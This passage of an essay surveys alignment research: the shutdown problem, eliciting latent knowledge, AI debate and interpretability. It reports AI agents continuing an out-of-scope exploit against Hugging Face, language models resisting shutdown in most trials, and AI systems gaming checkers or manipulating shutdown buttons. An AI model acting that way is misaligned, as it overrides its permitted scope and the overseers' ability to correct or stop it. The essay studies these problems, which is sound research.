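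Yampolskiy argues that many impossibility results together make a stronger case than one. This is true if they could fail to apply for unrelated reasons. Suppose a goal has a 60 per cent chance of success if no theorem applies, and each theorem has a 10 per cent chance of applying. One theorem lowers the goal's chance to 54 per cent. Ten independent theorems lower it to 21 per cent, because there is only a 35 per cent chance that none applies. But if all ten apply only when people need a perfect guarantee, then either all of them apply or none does, and the chance stays at 54 per cent. The survey supports the second case for deductive results, most of which rest on the same self-referential construction as Turing's proof.

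### Two ways to be wrong

Researchers could abandon a solvable problem if they give an impossibility claim too much weight, and people could rely on a guarantee that cannot exist if they give it too little. Because these errors have different consequences, the same estimate of the claim's probability can justify both continuing the research and refusing to rely on its results.

If a solution would be worth 100 times what the research costs, the research is worth funding whenever its chance of success exceeds 1 per cent. Release is justified only when the chance that the system is safe exceeds about 99 per cent, if a failure would do 100 times as much harm as a safe release would do good. An estimate of 18 or 54 per cent therefore supports research and rules out release. This is consistent with Yampolskiy's call for more effort and funding for safety research. He also quotes Richard Lipton's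 view that an impossibility proof should make researchers look harder at methods it doesn't cover.

A mistaken decision to stop research is also easier to reverse, although the years after *Perceptrons* suggest that this can take a long time. A disaster caused by a powerful system might leave nobody to correct the mistake.

### When the system searches for the bad case

In ordinary software, rare bad cases mostly arise by accident. Suppose a checker wrongly approves one program in a billion. If programmers submit a thousand programs without regard to the checker's weaknesses, the chance that it wrongly approves any of them is about one in a million. The one-in-a-billion figure no longer describes the risk when programs are selected to pass the checker. A capable AI system that can study the checker might deliberately find a bad program that passes, and training that rewards whatever the checker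 accepts can also produce such programs.

A system can look for gaps without being hostile. Großmann cites METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, which investigated an attack by OpenAI agents on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. One agent noted that the exploit was outside the intended scope, but continued because the task was otherwise impossible and other agents were doing the same. Großmann also reports a 2026 result by Sarah Ball and colleagues, who constructed language models for which no efficient filter can distinguish harmful prompts from harmless ones. This result is closer to practice than one about undecidability because it concerns filters with realistic limits on computing time.

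But even a capable adversary has limits. Cryptographers, whose field is one of Yampolskiy's examples of studying the worst case, take those limits into account. An attacker with unlimited time could break a cipher with a 128-bit key by trying all 2¹²⁸ keys. At a billion billion keys a second, that would take about 11 trillion years, so users ignore the possibility, though they still worry about faster attacks that nobody has found. A theorem about AI deserves more weight if a system with limited time and knowledge could reach the bad case.

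Designers also have an advantage over defenders of a computer network, because they help create the possible attacker. In a passage that Yampolskiy quotes, Tom Everitt and Marcus Hutter write that people get to decide the system's goals. A system with the right goals would not look for ways to defeat its checks. But designers can't rely on this when the check is meant to find out whether the system has the right goals.

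### What a theorem can support in policy

Researchers have drawn conflicting policy conclusions from similar limits. Yampolskiy recommends considering moratoriums and partial bans, and suggests building collections of narrow systems instead of one general system. *Risk of Existential Catastrophe* (2024), a press release about his later book, reports his view that nobody should develop AI without proof that people can control it. Großmann instead warns against waiting for a solution that may never come, and wants governments and companies to spend now on limiting harm and making institutions more resilient.

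The theorems can't settle this disagreement, because it also depends on how likely harm is, what AI would be good for, and how much risk people should accept. Nobody has proved that every aircraft will land safely, but regulators allow flights based on other evidence. They could demand much stronger evidence for a technology that might kill everyone, but the reason would be the size of the possible loss.

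Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, thinks a proof that alignment is impossible could help people coordinate not to build dangerous systems, since nobody wants an unaligned one. To have that effect, the proof would have to rule out achieving an acceptable level of risk, as well as zero risk. Yudkowsky once said that for a self-modifying AI, this would mean showing, for example, that the system can't keep its goals knowably stable over many rounds of modification with a low total probability of failure. This claim is much stronger than the claim that no checker is perfect.

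Existing theorems are more useful against specific promises. If a law relied on software to certify every possible AI agent as safe, Franco and Gershenson's theorem would show that the software couldn't do this. They also prove that agents that are safe separately can behave unsafely together. A regulator could therefore require a company to state which agents, tools and running times its certificate covers, and to test them in the combinations people will use.

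## Which approaches to alignment have been ruled out, and has that narrowed the search?

Researchers have rarely dropped an alignment method because of a general theorem. They usually do so because someone found a case where it fails, an experiment went badly, or people lost interest. These reasons are not equally good, and researchers have already returned to one approach they had written off.

### A machine that doesn't mind being switched off

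A system that maximises some quantity usually gets more of it by staying on, so it has a reason to stop people from switching it off. Armstrong (2010) proposed a way to remove that reason in *Utility indifference*. He imagined an AI guarded by someone with a finger on a detonator, and adjusted its utility function so that it expects the same utility whether or not the explosives go off, and therefore gains nothing by seizing the detonator.

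In *Corrigibility* (2015), Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues applied the idea to a shutdown button. They set five requirements: the agent should shut down when someone presses the button, not prevent anyone from pressing it, not cause it to be pressed, build only successors that also obey it, and otherwise pursue its normal goal.

Let U_N measure success at the normal goal and U_S measure how well the agent shuts down. An agent that simply switches from U_N to U_S when someone presses the button will try to influence the pressing. Suppose work is worth 10, shutdown is worth 0, and people will press the button with a probability of one half. The agent expects 5, so it would gladly pay 1 to disable the button and get 9. If shutdown were worth 20, it would try to get the button pressed. Indifference fixes this by adding a correction to U_S that depends on the agent's first action a:

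f(a) = E[U_N | not pressed, a] − E[U_S | pressed, a]

The agent now expects 10 in either case, and disabling the button would leave it with 9.

Soares and colleagues proved that this agent shuts down on command and won't give up any utility to change the chance that the button is pressed. They also found two failures. With the correction, the agent's total expected utility equals E[U_N | not pressed, a], so the quality of the shutdown no longer affects its first action. For example, an agent writing software for heavy machinery would not give up even a little utility to make the machinery stop on command.

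The other failure involves a coin that is worth 10 to the agent if it lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. An agent that just watches expects 5. If the agent built a small arm to press the button on tails, an unpressed button would mean the coin had landed heads, so the formula gives building the arm a value of 10 and the agent builds it. An agent that cannot reach the button might instead do something destructive after bad news so that people press it.

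These counterexamples are secure, since anyone can check the arithmetic, but they rule out only one formula. Soares and colleagues thought it possible that no simple combination of U_N and U_S works, but did not prove it. They noted that a later version of Armstrong's method avoids the problem with successors, though it still leads the agent to take bad gambles. In *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019), Holtman then built a safety layer for utility maximisers and proved that it works in a large set of "non-hostile universes", where no outside force is strong enough to break it.

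The philosopher Elliott Thornley formalized this difficulty as a theorem in 2024. Under six conditions on an agent's preferences and planning, an agent that prefers what it expects to happen if the shutdown button stays unpressed will reliably prevent the button from being pressed. An agent with the opposite preference will press the button itself. Thornley proposes training agents to have preferences only between outcomes in which they run for the same length of time. Such an agent wants to do better before any given shutdown time but has no preference between an early shutdown and a late one, so it has no reason to sacrifice anything to bring about either.

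*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) questions how much the theorem shows about catastrophic risk. One of the theorem's six conditions is that the agent cares only about the results, not about whether anyone tampered with the button. Thorstad gives the example of his dog, which would rather eat what it finds on a walk but drops it when asked, because the request changes its preference. He also argues that the technical solutions greatly reduce performance.

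The experimental evidence is mixed. Thorstad describes a test by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues in which thirteen language models solved maths problems and learned partway through that asking for the next problem would shut them down. The three most capable models resisted shutdown between 88 and 95 per cent of the time. An instruction to allow the shutdown reduced the rate to 0 per cent for GPT-5 and 2 per cent for o3, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. Researchers at Google DeepMind then eliminated the resistance in three leading models by explaining exactly how to comply. Some of the behaviour may therefore have come from unclear instructions, a cause that no theorem about preferences covers.

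*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) proves that no agent that maximises a single stream of reward can meet all five demands in every environment of a certain kind. In these environments, the agent can take an action that replaces its reward with a constant more than twice as high as anything it could otherwise earn. The result depends heavily on that assumption, because a reward maximiser has an incentive to take such an action.

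Nayebi gets around the result by scoring five things separately, in order of priority: waiting for a person's permission, keeping the switch working, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects, and doing the task. Suppose the task score lies between −10 and 10, and the weights are 43, 23, 22, 21 and 1. Waiting instead of acting gains 86 points on the first score and loses at most 44 + 21 + 20 = 85 on truth, irreversibility and the task, so the agent always waits.

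The five scores still add up to a single number, and the agent obeys because obedience scores higher than any other action. Nayebi proves exact obedience in a one-step game that has no action for rewriting rewards. Soares and colleagues had warned about the related approach of penalising deception, because a capable agent would look for behaviour that the definitions miss. Nayebi proves that small errors in the learned scores cause only a limited risk of failure, and regards getting accurate scores as the remaining problem.

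### Asking a network what it knows

A system that obeys a shutdown button is safe only if people know when to press it. Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu of the Alignment Research Center (ARC) addressed this in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2021). In their example, an AI guards a diamond in a vault, and a network called the predictor forecasts what the vault's camera will show. A thief could take the diamond and put a screen showing a picture of it in front of the camera. The predictor may contain the information that the diamond is gone, but the video it forecasts looks normal.

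ARC works on the problem as a game in which a builder proposes a training strategy and a breaker describes a possible situation where it fails. The builder then changes the strategy, and the game continues.

The builder might begin by training a second network, the reporter, to answer questions such as "is the diamond still there?" from the predictor's internal state, using only cases where people are sure of the answer. The breaker replies that the reporter might learn to predict what a person watching the video would believe. It would then answer every training case correctly, but would also answer "yes" when the thief has put up the screen.

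The builder could respond by penalising complicated reporters, hoping that reading off what the predictor knows is simpler than simulating a person. But a more capable predictor may represent the world in ways that take a long program to translate into human terms, while simulating a person gets no more complicated. If so, for a large enough predictor, the penalty would favour a reporter that simulates a person.

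Each round eliminates a strategy with a hypothetical counterexample. It is enough to show that training could produce the simulator, not that it would. This standard suits ARC's aim of finding a method that works in the worst case, but some of the discarded strategies may work well on real networks.

A prize contest in early 2022 drew 197 proposals, and ARC paid out $274,000, but the problem was still unsolved by 2025. After the contest, ARC moved to the more basic question of what counts as an explanation of a network's behaviour. If researchers could explain why the predictor normally expects to see a diamond, they could flag cases where it expects one for a different reason. ARC has since worked mostly on estimating what a network will do, including how often it produces rare outputs, by analysing its weights instead of running it many times.

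### Debates in which nobody can find the flaw

In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed that two AI systems argue for opposite answers in front of a human judge. They hoped that lying would be harder than refuting a lie, so a person could judge questions they couldn't answer alone. A debater can break a claim into smaller claims, and the opponent picks one to dispute. This repeats until the remaining claim is simple enough for the judge to check.

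After trials with human debaters on physics questions, Beth Barnes and Christiano reported in 2020 that a dishonest debater can build an argument with so many steps that the opponent knows it is wrong but cannot say where. They called this an obfuscated argument.

For example, suppose a dishonest debater claims that a large number is prime, although it is the product of two large primes. The debater splits the possible divisors up to the number's square root into a million ranges and claims that none contains a divisor. Fast tests can show that the number is not prime without finding its factors, so the honest debater knows that one of the claims is false. But finding which one requires factoring the number, and a random guess has a one-in-a-million chance of being right. A judge who sees only this argument cannot distinguish it from a correct one about a number that is prime.

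The counterexample holds as long as the honest debater cannot search every step, and it rules out the simple protocol as a general guarantee. It doesn't show that debates usually go wrong. In 2024 Akbir Khan and colleagues had people judge debates between language models about stories the judges had not read. The judges chose the right answer 88 per cent of the time, compared with 60 per cent without help. But the debaters could quote the story, which makes it easier to point to an error.

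In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras changed the protocol. One system, the prover, breaks the claim into parts. The other, the estimator, gives each part a probability instead of having to find the flaw. The prover gains by showing that an estimate is too high or too low. In the example, the estimator can give each range a 99.9999 per cent chance of containing no divisor. The prover can't correct any of these estimates without finding the factor, and over a million ranges the small doubts add up to enough to leave the conclusion unproved.

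But tiny doubts also undermine a correct argument that depends on a million steps. The proof therefore assumes stability, meaning that an honest prover can find an argument whose conclusion holds despite small errors in the estimates. Under that assumption, an honest debater can win with about as much computation as the opponent. Nobody knows how many of the questions people care about have stable arguments.

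### Sparse autoencoders

Researchers can also look inside a network to find out what it has learned. Anthropic (2023) wrote that the neuron, a single unit of a network, "turns out not to be a natural unit for human understanding", because many neurons seemed to respond to unrelated things. The usual explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons spreads each concept over many neurons. A sparse autoencoder is a second network trained to undo this. It rewrites the first network's activity as a combination of a few items, called latents, from a large dictionary. Researchers hope that each latent stands for one concept.

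In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported testing whether this helps with a practical task, detecting harmful requests to the language model Gemma 2 9B. Some of the requests were disguised with tricks that were absent from the training data. The researchers expected a detector built from a few clear concepts to work better on new tricks than a linear probe, a weighted sum of the model's raw activity.

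The linear probe instead did better than the autoencoder-based detectors on new data. On 3,850 test prompts from new sources, it scored a random harmful prompt higher than a random harmless one about 99.9 per cent of the time. Detectors that used a single latent couldn't fit the training data. Those with about 20 latents could, but did clearly worse than the probe on the new prompts. Training the autoencoders further on chat data closed only about half the gap. A linear probe trained on the autoencoder's reconstruction of the activity also did worse on new prompts, by up to 5 percentage points, which suggests that the autoencoder discards relevant information.

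The autoencoders did help clean the data. One of the most useful latents responded to question marks, which revealed that only the harmless examples contained questions. Removing such clues probably improved the linear probe too.

The team cut back its research on sparse autoencoders only partly because of this experiment. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels et al., 2025), a parallel study of many datasets, had found little advantage in using them. The blog post *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing* describes being "initially tricked by promising results" that disappeared when compared with a strong alternative. Later, *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin et al., 2026) tested autoencoders on artificial data built with known features and found that they recovered only 9 per cent of those features.

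Responding to the DeepMind results, Marks objected that even a perfect autoencoder might not beat a linear probe at detecting harmful intent. If so, the experiment shows a general limit of interpretability, that understanding the parts gives no advantage on this task, rather than a flaw in autoencoders. Smith and colleagues grant that they can't tell whether harmful intent isn't a simple combination of concepts or the autoencoder failed to learn the right ones. The results rule out these autoencoders for this task, but what followed was also partly a loss of interest, as Smith and colleagues acknowledge. They still recommend autoencoders for investigating unexplained behaviour.

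### The return of the neuron

Autoencoders became popular because researchers thought they had ruled out individual neurons as the unit for understanding a network, but that conclusion came into doubt in 2026. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata revisits evidence he helped produce. The best-known example was a neuron in an image-recognition network that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. In 2019, he and Chris Olah found a group of neurons that seemed to store the concept of a car among unrelated dog neurons. It was the only such circuit they showed, and Cammarata now says that no later part of the network uses the combination.

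He attributes most of the confusion to weak tools and to faults in the network's design. After he retrained it with standard improvements, 99 to 100 per cent of the neurons in its last layer were easy to interpret, compared with almost none before. Many odd combinations also have a history that explains them. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then the phrase "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

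Neurons in language models can have positive or negative activity, and Cammarata treats these two directions, or poles, separately. He estimates that about 90 per cent of the poles in the open model Qwen3-32B have one main job. In 2023, a project he had started at OpenAI found only about 1.7 per cent of neurons interpretable. He calls his essay a working hypothesis, and the percentage depends on what counts as one job.

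Others had independent evidence. In January, *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) had shown that describing a model's activity takes no more neurons than autoencoder latents. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at what neurons add to a model's output as well as what activates them, and checked their explanations by switching neurons off. They found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 per cent of the sampled cases or fewer. One neuron responds to two seemingly unrelated things, a password-cracking program and the fourth Gospel, and adds the word "John" in both cases.

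Some researchers remain sceptical. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, Chris Potts of Stanford called Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch, and ARC's Jacob Hilton wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01 per cent of the inner workings of leading models. *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons* (Linsefors, 2026) agrees with Cammarata about neurons but predicts superposition in the residual stream, the running total that each layer reads and adds to.

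Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) argue in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, a companion paper to Cammarata's essay, that only a few neurons matter at a time. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) repeated their measurement on 23 models. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed to keep predictions nearly unchanged falls from 37.9 to 21.5 per cent as models grow, but the number needed for each word or word fragment rises from about 14,000 to 286,000, which is too many for anyone to read even if each neuron is readable. inneratom-ai did not test whether each neuron has a single function.

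Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, found that neurons usually detect harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples, so neurons have not yet passed the test that autoencoders failed. They do steer a model's behaviour about as well as trained methods. The work makes neurons candidates again for explaining a network, but it doesn't show that they are the best tool for monitoring one.

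| Approach | What went wrong | Kind of elimination | How secure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utility indifference | The agent neglects its successors' shutdown and manipulates its own button | Counterexample, with proof | Secure for the 2015 formula only |
| A reporter trained on easy questions | It may learn to say what people would believe | Hypothetical counterexample | Secure as a worst case, but no evidence of how often it happens |
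| Debate in its 2018 form | An honest debater may be unable to locate a flaw | Counterexample, found through experiments | Secure if debaters have limited computing time |
| Sparse autoencoders | Linear probes detect harmful requests better | Experiment, then some loss of interest | Secure for that task, weak for others |
| Single neurons | They seemed to mix unrelated concepts | Experiment, then loss of interest | Largely withdrawn, though still disputed |

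### Has the list become shorter?

Adam Shimi gave an optimistic account of such failures in *Productive Mistakes, Not Perfect Answers* (2022). He would not bet on any existing alignment proposal, but thought the field was making progress. In his view, research usually advances when someone proposes an idea that looks strange and insufficient, and others correct it, keeping a small useful part and discarding the rest. It rarely advances through a single insight that is clearly correct. On this view, researchers should value a proposal for what its failure can teach them about the problem.

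One reader objected that Shimi assumed alignment can be solved. Some famous problems in mathematics and computing turned out to be unsolvable, and learning this showed people they should work on something else. Another reader replied that results against particular techniques would fit Shimi's argument well, but that nobody had proved that the approaches he discussed would fail. The first reader wanted a broader search for a contradiction in the idea of alignment itself, comparable to Gödel's answer to Hilbert. If everyone assumes that a solution exists, nobody will look for such a proof. Shimi was open to this and sent the first reader a classic paper on impossibility proofs in distributed computing.

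The two positions are compatible, and the cases above suggest that the narrower kind of negative result is more useful at present. Debate is the best example of a productive mistake, because researchers found the precise cause of its failure, designed a new protocol to address it, and identified the assumption that remains. The autoencoder results were less informative because several explanations fit them equally well.

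Nate Soares was more pessimistic. In a 2022 essay, he reviewed other researchers' plans and concluded that most missed the hard part of the problem. He expects a system's abilities to carry over to new situations better than its good behaviour does. If he is right, a plan can handle every counterexample in this section and still fail.

The list of live options has not shrunk. Researchers dropped a formula, some training strategies, a debate protocol and a use of autoencoders, but they have added incomplete preferences, ranked scores, prover-estimator debate and ARC's work on explanations, and have gone back to neurons. By the reasoning of the catch-all calculation, the ease of finding new hypotheses suggests that many more remain unexplored. However, the demands on a new proposal have become more specific. Anyone who proposes a shutdown method now has to explain how it handles successors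 and the coin, and a new debate protocol has to deal with the million ranges.

### Alignment research and the five signs

The signs of a maturing field give alignment research a mixed score.

| Sign | Score | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Assumptions varied | yes | Work on shutdown and debate changed one condition at a time |
| Positive results near the limit | mostly no | The new protocols have guarantees, but nobody has shown how much weaker their assumptions could be |
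| Effort moved to open routes | yes | Researchers moved to new debate protocols, linear probes and neurons |
| Promises changed | partly | Some interpretability teams have lowered their aims |
| New kinds of theorem | partly | Stability is a new condition, but many results about verification reuse Turing's construction |

The score for effort is generous, because the move away from neurons was a mistake if Cammarata is right. A field can abandon an approach too early, and an observer in 2023 would have counted the move to autoencoders as a healthy response to negative evidence.

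The clearest change in what researchers promise came from Anthropic's interpretability team, which had long aimed to break networks down completely into understandable parts. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) announced on 3 December that the team now concentrates on work likely to help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. But the team's reasons include a growing need to investigate misbehaving models and the worry that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. The team was therefore responding to urgent problems at least as much as to negative results.

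Progress has also been uneven. The obfuscated-arguments problem had a partial answer within five years, while nine years passed between the failures of utility indifference and Thornley's theorem. The field most lacks positive results that match its impossibility results. In distributed computing, Chandra, Toueg and Hadzilacos proved exactly how much information about crashes is needed to reach consensus. A comparable result for debate would show whether an honest debater needs stable arguments to win or whether something weaker is enough.
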